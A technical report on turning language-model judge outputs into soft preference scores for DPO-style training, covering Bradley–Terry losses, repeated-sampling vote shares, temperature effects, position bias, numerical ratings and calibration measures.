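# Soft preference scores from language-model judges: repeated sampling, numerical ratings and token log-probabilities

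## Preference labels, judges and what a soft score can mean

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model using comparisons. A developer takes a prompt, such as "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue", and has a model write two answers. Someone reads both and records which is better. Training on many thousands of these records makes the model more likely to write answers like the winners and less likely to write answers like the losers. Developers like comparisons because people can usually choose between two answers faster than they can write a good one.

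A preference is usually recorded as a binary label, which shows which answer won but not how strongly it was preferred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, lists human annotators, expert raters, AI feedback and task verifiers as possible sources of these labels. In this report, a judge is a language model prompted to compare or rate answers. Its output can also yield a soft score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates a preference probability, which is the probability that a given party prefers answer 1 to answer 2 for a given prompt. It matters a great deal who that party is, and the score alone does not identify them.

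### From a comparison to a training loss

Training needs a formula that ties the labels to something adjustable. Most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single quality, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and sets

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

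The sign $\succ$ means "wins against", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two answers of equal quality give 0.5. A quality gap of 0.85 gives 0.70, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both answers doesn't change the result.

This assumption is a convenience, as most of its users know. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the model as a local approximation and says that it does not make human values literally scalar or logistic. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, describes two ways real preferences violate the assumption. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different attribute decides each comparison, and no set of qualities can reproduce this cycle. Annotators also differ from one another, but the formula allows only one quality per answer.

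In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the labels and then train the language model to earn high reward without drifting far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop the separate reward model. They start from the same goal, which is to maximise expected reward minus a penalty, weighted by a constant $\beta$, for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (normally the model before preference training). That problem has a known solution: the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Solving this for the reward gives

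$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to estimate in practice. It depends on the prompt alone, however, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards, and the Bradley–Terry model needs nothing but the difference. What remains is a reward gap that one can compute from the trained model $\pi_\theta$ and the reference model:

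$$h=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right].$$

Write $h_{w,l}$ for this gap when the winner takes the place of answer 1 and the loser that of answer 2. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then minimises the following average over all the labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(h_{w,l})\big].$$

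For a single pair, the loss is $-\log\sigma(h)$ if answer 1 won and $-\log\sigma(-h)$ if answer 2 won. At the start, the trained model equals the reference model, so $h$ is zero and the loss for every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The update is large while the model's implicit ranking contradicts the label, and it shrinks as the gap grows in the winner's favor.

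The loss on a binary preference label shrinks as the reward gap between the two responses grows, but it never reaches zero. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that a binary label amounts to a target probability of 1, which the Bradley–Terry model reaches only with an infinite reward gap. A model trained long enough on such labels will therefore keep widening the gap, even on pairs where the winner was barely better.

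### A probability in place of the label

Suppose now that the label is a matter of chance, and that answer 1 wins with probability $p$. Write $\ell_1=-\log\sigma(h)$ for the loss if answer 1 wins and $\ell_2=-\log\sigma(-h)$ for the loss if answer 2 wins. The expected loss, as Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write it for DPO, is

$$p\,\ell_1+(1-p)\,\ell_2.$$

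This expression is just the definition of an expectation, so it adds no new assumption, and a soft score can serve as $p$. Suppose ten people judge the same pair and seven choose answer 1. Their ten binary labels contribute $7\ell_1+3\ell_2$ to the total loss, and so does a single record with a soft score of 0.7 and a weight of ten. An ordinary binary label is the special case in which $p$ is 1 or 0.

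The slope of the expected loss with respect to $h$ is $\sigma(h)-p$, which is zero where $\sigma(h)=p$, at $h=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For $p=0.7$, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61 at a gap of about 0.85. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) likewise describes training with this loss as continuing until the model's own estimate of the preference matches the soft label, though the paper goes on to propose a different loss.

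A target of 0.7 sets the reward gap $h$ to about 0.85, but it does not make the trained model write answer 1 seven times in ten. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, a gap of 0.85 requires the odds of answer 1 against answer 2 to rise to about 4,800 times the reference model's odds. Factors this large are less extreme than they sound, because long answers have very small probabilities. A target of 0.5 sets $h$ to zero, which leaves the reference model's odds between the two answers unchanged. If the reference model was a thousand times more likely to write answer 2, a target of 0.5 keeps it that way.

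### Judges and the order of the answers

A judge comparing two answers reads one before the other, and it may favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. This tendency is called position bias, and one can measure it by judging every pair twice, once in each order. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, did this with two small open models from 2024. When asked to write a probability without reasoning first, Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 49.6% of pairs, and Gemma-2-9B did so for 73.0%. Both are weak judges by 2026 standards, so the size of the effect is dated, but the test applies to any judge.

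The standard remedy is swap averaging, which means judging each pair in both orders and averaging the two scores. If a judge gives answer 1 a score of 0.80 when it appears first and 0.60 when it appears second, the swap-averaged score is 0.70, and the difference of 0.20 shows how much the order mattered. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* used this procedure for the labels in its experiments, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the judge.

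Averaging a judge's scores over both answer orders cancels its position bias and leaves the effect of the answers' content, which may be zero. A judge that always picks the answer it sees first scores answer 1 at 1.0 in one order and 0.0 in the other. The average is 0.5, the same as if the judge had compared the answers and found them equal. It is therefore useful to keep both scores as well as their mean.

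### How to tell whether a score is right

A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, answer 1 wins in 70% of all the pairs to which a calibrated judge gives 0.7. Researchers commonly report three quantities, which can lead to different conclusions.

The mean squared error averages $(s-p^*)^2$ over all pairs, where $s$ is the score and $p^*$ is the preference probability for that pair. It requires a known $p^*$, which in practice has to be estimated from several votes on each pair. With ten independent votes and a true value of 0.7, the observed share is typically off by about 0.14. The Brier score needs only one binary outcome $y$ per pair, 1 if answer 1 won and 0 if it lost, and averages $(s-y)^2$. Expected calibration error sorts the scores into bins (Li and colleagues use ten) and averages the absolute difference between the average score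 and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of pairs in the bin.

In this example, 70% of people prefer answer 1 in each of ten pairs. One person votes on each pair, and answer 1 wins seven of the ten votes. One judge gives every pair a score of 0.7, and another gives every pair 0.9. The table also shows what happens if the researcher first replaces each vote with the majority view, which is answer 1 for all ten pairs.

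| Measure | Judge at 0.7 | Judge at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error against 0.7 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Brier score, single votes | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Expected calibration error, single votes | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier score, majority labels | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Expected calibration error, majority labels | 0.30 | 0.10 |

When scored against single votes, the perfect judge still has a Brier score of 0.21, because the expected value of $(s-y)^2$ equals $(s-p^*)^2+p^*(1-p^*)$, an identity that Li and colleagues use in a proof. The second term comes from disagreement among people, which no judge can remove. Subtracting it leaves the squared error, so the Brier score ranks judges in the same order as the squared error does.

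With majority labels, the order reverses. The judge that overstates the agreement now looks better on both measures, because the researcher has discarded the 30% minority before scoring. Li and colleagues follow convention and binarise the preference distribution before computing the Brier score and calibration error, keeping the full distribution only for the squared error. A low calibration error computed this way shows that a judge's confidence matches how often it picks the majority view, but not that it matches the size of the majority.

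A judge can also have low calibration error without distinguishing between pairs. If half the pairs have a true value of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, a judge that gives every pair 0.7 has a calibration error of zero in expectation, but its mean squared error against the true values is 0.04.

### Four things that 0.7 may mean

Using any of these measures requires first deciding what the score estimates. There are at least four candidates, and papers on soft labels switch between them.

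A soft score of 0.7 can mean a **population share**, where 70 per cent of some population prefer answer 1. Li and colleagues define this share as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers a given answer. The same share can arise if everyone has a fixed opinion and seven in ten favour answer 1, or if everyone wavers and would choose answer 1 on seven occasions out of ten. A single round of votes cannot distinguish these cases. Kim and colleagues count this kind of inconsistency over time among the sources of noise in human labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) computed shares from four public datasets with several votes per pair. The population may not consist of people, however. The main targets in *Judging with Confidence* are ten votes per pair from the language model Gemini-2.5-Flash, prompted each time with a randomly chosen persona such as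 a safety advocate or an everyday user.

**Repeat rate.** If asked the same question repeatedly, the judge would choose answer 1 in 70% of calls. This rate applies to a particular model, prompt and set of sampling settings. Repeated calls can measure it to any precision without asking any people. Nothing in how a judge works guarantees that the rate tracks the share of people who prefer answer 1, so that has to be tested empirically.

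A soft score can express **confidence**, as when the judge assigns a 70% probability that answer 1 is better by some standard, such as correct arithmetic. Which answer is better by that standard is a matter of fact, and the score reflects missing information about it, so checking the arithmetic would move the score to 0 or 1. No such check would remove a 70/30 split over tone, because the split itself is what the score measures. Statisticians call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic and uncertainty in the outcome itself aleatoric. Li and colleagues class the output of their trained judges as mainly aleatoric.

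**Strength.** Answer 1 is moderately better. This is a statement of degree and becomes a probability only through a model such as Bradley–Terry. Binary labels do not record it; as *ResponseRank* (2025) puts the difficulty, they identify the order of two answers and leave out the distance between them. A preference probability does not recover the distance either. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, add a noise scale $q$ for each prompt, so that

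$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right).$$

Multiplying both rewards and the noise scale by ten leaves every preference probability unchanged. For example, a reward gap of 0.85 and a gap of 8.5 with ten times the noise both give a probability of 0.70. The paper's method therefore takes the direction and strength of a preference as separate entries in the data.

### Three cases

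Three simple cases suggest that the four readings do not usually give similar numbers, so it matters in practice which one is meant. The entries below are illustrations, not measurements.

| Case | Population share | Repeat rate | Confidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two near-identical answers | about 0.5 | anywhere from 0 to 1 | near 0 or 1 if the standard covers the difference | about 0.5 |
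| A contested political question | 0.5 in an evenly split population | anywhere from 0 to 1 | undefined until someone names a standard | large, with opposite signs for the two camps |
| A slight advantage that everyone notices | 1.0 | near 1 | near 1 | about 0.55 |

Suppose two answers differ by only one comma. People forced to choose between them will split roughly evenly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes such annotations as carrying no signal, because the annotator had no preference to report. A language-model judge may still return the same verdict on every call because of position bias or some habit of phrasing. Averaging over both answer orders addresses only the position bias. If the standard is a style guide that requires the comma, the judge can also be almost certain which answer is better, even though people wouldn't care about the difference.

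In the political case, one answer argues for lowering the voting age to sixteen, the other argues against it, and the population is evenly and firmly divided. The share is again 0.5, but not because of indifference, since every individual would choose the same answer tomorrow. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* attributes this sort of disagreement to legitimate differences in values. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same distinction with a more ordinary example, separating annotators' mistakes from cases in which one user wants a detailed answer and another finds it too long. In a different country, the share may be 0.7 for the same two answers.

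More comparisons of the same kind do not necessarily help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that pairwise choices from a mixed group cannot identify the distribution of preferences behind them, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers. The training method does not settle whose view should prevail either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that DPO has no theory of whose preferences count, a problem it inherits from the reward models it replaced.

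Readings of a soft score conflict most directly when one answer is only slightly better. Suppose two answers are the same except that answer 2 ends by repeating its opening sentence. Everyone picks answer 1, and nobody thinks the difference matters much. If the score is a population share, it should be 1.0. If it measures strength of preference, *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* argues that it should be far below 1 for a marginal preference like this one. Both readings are correct, because they describe different quantities. The plain Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this case, because it ties small gaps to divided opinion. Adding the noise scale of Khorasani and colleagues lets the model represent it, since a gap of 0.2 and a noise scale of 0.04 give a probability of 0.993.

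The slope of the training loss, $\sigma(h)-p$, depends only on the score and the current state of the model, not on the reason for the score, so a 0.5 from the comma has the same effect as a 0.5 from the voting age. In both cases training holds the model to the reference model's odds between the two answers. That is harmless for the comma. For the voting age it preserves whatever lean the reference model already had on that pair, which may be far from what a developer meant by "evenly split". With the repeated sentence, training can instead change the model too much. A score of 1.0 makes training widen the gap indefinitely over a trivial flaw, while a score of 0.55 stops it at a gap of 0.2. Someone who wants to predict how people would vote should prefer the 1.0, and someone who wants large differences in quality to drive the training should prefer the 0.55. Developers have to choose between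 these aims before assigning scores, because no later step in the training can recover that choice.

### Getting the number out of a judge

Kim and colleagues list three ways to obtain a soft score from a judge. Repeated sampling gives the judge the same comparison many times and takes the vote share, the fraction of calls in which the judge chose answer 1. For a numerical rating, the prompt asks the judge to write the score in its reply. The token-probability score takes the judge's log-probabilities for the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) that name the two answers, and converts them into two probabilities that sum to one.

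## Counting votes from repeated sampling

To collect votes by repeated sampling, a developer writes a prompt that contains the user's request and both answers and asks which answer is better. The developer also sets the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. It must be above zero and is often set to 1. The judge then receives the comparison $N$ times, in calls that share no memory. Half of the calls show answer 1 first, and the rest show answer 2 first. A short script extracts the verdict from each reply, matches it to answer 1 or answer 2, and counts the votes for each.

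Let $v_i$ be 1 if call $i$ chose answer 1 and 0 if it chose answer 2. The vote share is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i.$$

It estimates $p$, the judge's repeat rate over an unlimited number of calls. The estimate is right on average, and when the calls are independent its standard error (the typical distance between $\hat p$ and $p$) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many calls. The vote share also moves in steps of $1/N$, so ten votes can give 0.7 or 0.8 but never 0.75.

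| Votes | Step between scores | Standard error at $p=0.7$ | Chance of identical votes at $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.229 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.145 | 35% |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.084 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.003% |

If the judge picks answer 1 with probability $p=0.7$, ten votes split evenly about 10% of the time and favour answer 2 about 5% of the time. Alternating the order of the answers slightly reduces the standard error when position affects the judge's choice. For example, if the judge picks answer 1 in 90% of calls in one order and 50% in the other, five calls in each order give a standard error of 0.130 instead of 0.145.

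Unanimous votes cause a different problem. At $p=0.9$, ten votes agree about 35% of the time, and the developer then usually records a score of 1.0, although ten votes out of ten are compatible, at the 95% level, with any $p$ above about 0.74. In the plain training loss these errors partly cancel, because the slope $\sigma(h)-\hat p$ is linear in the score and pairs with $p=0.9$ receive an average score of 0.9. They don't cancel if the model learns each pair separately, because no finite gap minimizes the loss for a score of 1.0.

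### Ten votes per pair in the maternal-health data

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, used ten votes per pair to build a dataset for a maternal health programme that the nonprofit ARMMAN runs by phone. Health workers can make only a limited number of live calls each week, which the group's simulation sets at 210 for 2,100 mothers. The language model's task is to turn an instruction about priorities into a reward function, a formula that gives points based on a mother's attributes. For the instruction "prioritize midday calls and NGO-registered users", one such formula adds three points for a mother who fits both descriptions.

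Human annotation would have been expensive, so the group used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the judge. For each of 190 instructions, GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 candidate reward functions, and the group simulated how each one would allocate calls. They then drew 50 pairs of functions per instruction and asked the model ten times which function in each pair was better. This gave 9,500 pairs and 95,000 votes.

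Each score in this dataset is a multiple of 0.1 and shows how often GPT-4o-mini repeats its verdict across ten calls. The paper's main text does not give the temperature of the calls or the order of the answers, so position bias may account for some of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues did randomise the order when they later compared fine-tuned models. They also warn that reliable judge labels are hard to get for this task, partly because the instructions are ambiguous. For example, "midday" could mean only the slot from 12:30 to 3 pm, or it could include the slot that starts at 10:30. If GPT-4o-mini reads the word too broadly in every call, all ten votes contain the same mistake and the score may still be 1.0.

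### What repetition leaves out

Suppose the developer wants the share of people who prefer answer 1, and call it $p^*$. The expected squared error of the vote share is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p^*)^2\big]=\frac{p(1-p)}{N}+(p-p^*)^2.$$

More votes reduce the sampling variance but not the judge's bias. If 70% of people prefer answer 1 but the judge picks it in 85% of calls, the root-mean-square error of the vote share is 0.19 with ten votes and 0.154 with a hundred, and it never falls below 0.15. Li and colleagues found that going from 10 to 30 votes lowered the mean squared error of Gemma-2-9B only from 0.125 to 0.122.

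Repeated sampling captures only some of the possible disagreement, even among votes from language models. Resending the same prompt varies the sampled tokens and, if the judge reasons before answering, the reasoning text. The other sources of disagreement in the table stay fixed unless the developer deliberately changes them.

| Source of variation | Present when one prompt is repeated? | How to include it |
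|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | Yes, above temperature zero | Repeat the call |
| Reasoning text | Yes, if the judge writes one | Repeat the whole reply, including the reasoning |
| Answer order | No | Show each order equally often |
| Prompt wording | No | Draw a new wording for each call |
| Persona | No | Assign a new persona for each call |
| Judge model | No | Collect votes from several models |

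*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two imaginary judges that each choose candidate A half the time. The first chooses at random, with equal odds, under every wording of the prompt. The second always chooses A under half of the wordings and always chooses B under the rest. If a developer repeats a single prompt, A's share of the votes will be near 0.5 for the first judge and exactly 0 or 1 for the second. If the developer draws a new wording for every call, the share will be about 0.5 for both.

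To measure these effects in real judges, Feng and colleagues combined several prompt wordings with both answer orders and repeated each combination. They took the chance that two calls disagree when wording and order are drawn at random for each call, and divided it into parts due to wording, order, the interaction of the two, and the variation that remains between identical calls. On 50 items with six wordings, variation between identical calls accounted for 76% of the total for Qwen3.6 and 89% for GPT-OSS. For Gemma-3-27B and Claude Haiku 4.5, answer order was the largest part, so repeating one prompt in one order would miss the main reason these two judges change their verdicts.

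Small samples can also make wording look important when it isn't. Feng and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen identical prompts under different labels, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two calls per combination, the usual estimate of that effect was still 0.041, while their corrected estimate was −0.005. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes the opposite risk for scoring instructions: a deployed judge uses one phrasing, so its scores include variance from that choice, which repeated calls with the same phrasing cannot measure.

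Giving the judge personas changes the quantity being estimated. Li and colleagues drew a persona for each Gemini-2.5-Flash vote and sampled at temperature 1.0, so their vote shares averaged over imagined people as well as over sampled tokens. The standard error formula still holds, with $p$ now the average over personas. Collecting more votes does not show whether the personas resemble a real population.

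Changing the judge model can matter more than changing the prompt, though much of the evidence comes from numerical scores. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the choice of judge explained 8.7% of score variance, the prompting strategy 1.2%, and their interaction 5.6%. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94% of the variance in its benchmark results at the default setting to differences between judges. These figures probably overstate the effect on votes, because a judge that scores every answer two points higher still picks the same winner. Adding judges helps only if they provide new information. When *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) added four exact copies of an existing judge to the pool, its stopping rule learned to ignore them.

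### How often judges change their verdicts

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. The pairs were deliberately close, with both answers scoring above 9 out of 10 on average. Across the two judges, 13.6% of votes went against the majority for their pair. The median pair had only 4% of votes against the majority for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, but eight pairs per judge had more than 20%. Vote shares from these judges therefore tend to be near 0 or 1 even when the answers are of similar quality. Yagubyan randomised the answer order between calls, so the 13.6% reflects both token sampling and any position bias.

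In the same study, one vote matched the majority of the 50 calls 86.6% of the time. Agreement rose to 90% with about three votes and 95% with 11. On the 15 pairs with the most disagreement, reaching 90% took 15 votes. A soft score takes more votes, because it must estimate the size of the majority as well as its direction. A second wording of the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and the two judges agreed on only 22 of the 29 pairs. The exact percentages may not carry over to other judges, because the set of pairs is small and both judges come from one company.

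*Rating Roulette* (2025) found lower consistency on MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions. It ran each judge three times and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Llama 3.1 scored 0.265, DeepSeek-R1 0.507 and Qwen 3 0.563. Even Qwen 3 gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report much steadier judges in *Reliability without Validity*. They ran 16 models three to five times per item, in both answer orders, and found an average test–retest reliability of 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. But they set the temperature to zero and turned off built-in reasoning where available, and both choices tend to make repeated replies more alike. When Feng and colleagues let Gemma4-31B reason before its verdict on 32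 items, the chance that two identical calls disagreed rose from 0.013 to 0.093. Norman and colleagues' figures are therefore closer to a best case than to what a developer should expect from votes at temperature 1.

Consistency on its own is weak evidence of quality. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability that Norman and colleagues measured, 0.992, yet it favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons, when 50% would be neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and chose its favoured position 62.5% of the time. Some newer models did far better, including Claude Opus 4.6, which was within half a percentage point of neutral, but GPT-5.4 was still about eight points away. Because a consistent judge can still be a poor one, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports self-consistency and agreement with human ratings separately.

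Benchmark averages can hide the instability of individual verdicts. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated its GPT-4o mini scores ten times on 200 instances per task, and the 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. A soft label describes a single pair, so its noise is not reduced by averaging over items.

### Temperature changes the target

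Before sampling a token, a model divides each candidate's raw score, or logit, by the temperature $T$ and converts the results into probabilities. For a judge that answers immediately with one of two tokens whose logits differ by $a$, the repeat rate is

$$p(T)=\sigma(a/T).$$

If $p$ is 0.70 at temperature 1, it is 0.60 at temperature 2, 0.84 at 0.5 and 0.99 at 0.2. A thousand votes at temperature 0.5 will therefore give a precise estimate of 0.84. None of these values is correct in general, because the formula contains no information about people's preferences. Temperature does not change the ranking of pairs in this simple case, because $\sigma(a/T)$ rises with $a$ at every temperature. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) found a similar pattern in numerical scores from five calls on each of 30 items. The average standard deviation of the scores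 grew from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, while their rank correlation with the intended level stayed near 0.88.

The formula does not apply when the judge reasons before giving its verdict, because temperature then affects every token of the reasoning. The votes average over many reasoning texts, each with its own verdict probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) finds that reasoning sharpens the distribution over verdicts, which is sometimes harmful.

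Lowering the temperature makes repeated votes agree more often, but it can also make them depend more on the prompt's wording. Feng and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B on 40 items with 48 wordings. When the temperature dropped from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while the part of the variation due to wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. Two wordings that lean slightly in opposite directions illustrate their explanation. At temperature 1, the judge might choose answer 1 in 60% of calls under one wording and 40% under the other. Near temperature 0, these become 100% and 0%, so a small difference in wording determines the score.

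At temperature zero, the judge always outputs the most probable token, so in principle every call with the same prompt returns the same reply. The share within each order is then 0 or 1, swap averaging can give only 0, 0.5 or 1, and extra votes add nothing. In practice, hosted models still vary a little. Yagubyan measured 2.8% of votes outside the majority for GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, with one pair at 50%, and suggests rounding differences and request batching as the likely causes. This variation is a poor basis for a preference probability.

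### Ties, unanimous votes and stopping early

Some prompts let the judge declare a tie, which usually counts as half a vote for each answer. Six votes for answer 1, two for answer 2 and two ties then give answer 1 a score of 0.70, whereas dropping the ties gives 0.75. Unreadable replies need a rule as well, because dropping them can leave very few votes. In one of Feng and colleagues' panels, 82% of Claude Haiku 4.5's outputs were invalid, which would leave about two usable votes in ten.

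An even split between the answers gives a soft score of 0.5, but if the votes must produce a winner, the developer needs a rule for handling even splits. Feng and colleagues collected groups of four Qwen votes, two with the answers in each order, and found that even splits rose from 19% at temperature 1 to 39% at temperature 0. The lower temperature reduced accuracy by 1.9 percentage points if even splits counted as abstentions and raised it by 8.0 points if a coin flip settled them. Neither change is clearly different from zero, but the difference between the two changes is. In five sets of votes at temperature 0, 905 of Qwen's 929 even splits occurred because all four votes went to whichever answer appeared first.

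Unanimous votes need care with the robust training method that Kim and colleagues propose. For a score $q$, the method considers preference probabilities within $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ of $q$, where the constant $\rho$ sets the amount of caution. With $\rho=0.1$, a score of 0.9 gets a margin of 0.095, but a score of 1.0 gets none. A pair with a true rate of 0.9 therefore has no margin in the 35% of cases where ten votes agree. For binary labels, Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with $1-\epsilon$ and 0 with $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and a developer can do the same to unanimous votes. Another standard choice is $(k+1)/(N+2)$, where $k$ is the number of votes for answer 1 and $N$ is the total number of votes. This score depends on the number of votes, so ten out of ten becomes 0.92 and two out of two becomes 0.75. The drawback is that it pulls every pair's score towards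 0.5, so seven out of ten becomes 0.67.

Stopping when the first few votes agree saves calls but exaggerates certainty. Suppose the developer stops if the first four votes match and otherwise continues to ten. At $p=0.9$, with no position bias, this takes about six calls on average. It also records the pair as certain 66% of the time, compared with 35% when all ten votes are always collected, and raises the average score from 0.9 to 0.94. This bias does not cancel over many pairs, so early stopping is safer for choosing a winner than for estimating a probability, unless the developer corrects the scores afterwards.

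A better way to reduce the number of calls is to make more of them on uncertain pairs and fewer on clear ones, as *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes for numerical scores. With simulated calls on 100 items, *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) matched the accuracy of giving every item the same number of calls, while using 81–88% fewer. Its task was to count the items that a judge would give the top mark more than 75% of the time, and calls on clear cases contribute almost nothing to such a count. The saving is smaller for a developer who needs an accurate score for every pair. Total squared error is lowest when each pair's number of calls is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a pair with $p = 0.5$ should get only about 1.7 times as many calls as a pair with $p = 0.9$.

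## Asking the judge for a numerical rating

A developer can ask the judge for one of three kinds of number instead of a verdict. The first is the probability that answer 1 is better. The second is a signed strength of preference, such as a whole number from −3 (answer 2 is much better) to +3 (answer 1 is much better). The third is a separate quality score for each answer, say from 0 to 10. The probability is already a soft score, but the developer has to convert the other two, which describe quality.

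What a probability from a judge means depends on how the request is worded. The answer to "What percentage of adult readers would prefer answer 1?" is a population share, while the answer to "How confident are you that answer 1 is more accurate?" is the judge's confidence. Li and colleagues prompted their judges to give the probability that the second answer was better and to write it inside a marked field, which a short script then read.

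### Converting quality scores

Suppose a judge gives the two answers quality scores $u_1$ and $u_2$. The usual conversion is the Bradley–Terry model with the judge's scores in place of the rewards:

$$\text{soft score}=\sigma\big(k\,(u_1-u_2)\big).$$

The constant $k$ sets how strongly a one-point difference in ratings affects the soft score. Ratings of 8 and 7 give a soft score of 0.62 when $k$ is 0.5, 0.73 when $k$ is 1, and 0.88 when $k$ is 2.

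| Difference in scores | $k=0.5$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The developer has to fit $k$ to labelled pairs, because the judge's reply does not determine it. The standard method is to minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(k\,d)$ over $k$, where $d$ is the winner's score minus the loser's. If people prefer the higher-scored answer in 65% of the pairs that differ by one point, those pairs alone imply $k=0.62$. The formula then predicts 78% for pairs that differ by two points. If the observed figure is 68%, no single $k$ fits both differences, and the developer would do better to use the observed percentage for each score difference.

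A fitted $k$ is valid only for the judge, prompt and scale that produced the scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, $k$ should be about a tenth of its value on a scale from 0 to 10. A developer who keeps $k=1$ on the larger scale will turn scores of 80 and 70 into a soft score of 0.99995. The soft score estimates a population share if $k$ is fitted to people's votes, or the judge's repeat rate if $k$ is fitted to the judge's own pairwise verdicts.

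A signed strength $t$ converts in the same way, as $\sigma(k\,t)$, and needs only one call per order. But with either signed strengths or separate scores, no choice of $k$ can distinguish a slight advantage that everyone notices from one that people disagree about.

One conversion needs no $k$ but requires several scores for each answer. Suppose repeated calls give answer 1 an 8 in 60% of cases and a 7 in the rest, while answer 2 gets an 8 in 20% and a 7 in the rest. If one score is drawn at random for each answer, answer 1 scores higher 48% of the time and the two tie 44% of the time. Counting ties as half gives 0.70. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tests a version of this rule, called probability of superiority, with score distributions taken from token probabilities. With GPT-4o as the judge, the mean squared error against the average human vote on MT-Bench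 was 0.103, compared with 0.145 when the rule used only the most likely score for each answer. The result still describes how the judge's scores vary, so its agreement with human votes needs to be measured each time.

### Separate scores and ties

When the judge rates each answer in a separate prompt, neither answer comes first, so position bias between the two cannot arise. The developer can also reuse each score in every comparison that involves that answer. But the judge never sees the answers together. If two solutions to a problem diverge at the fourth step, a judge that reads them side by side can see where one of them went wrong. A judge that reads one solution at a time has to find the error without that help, and has to apply the same standard in two separate calls.

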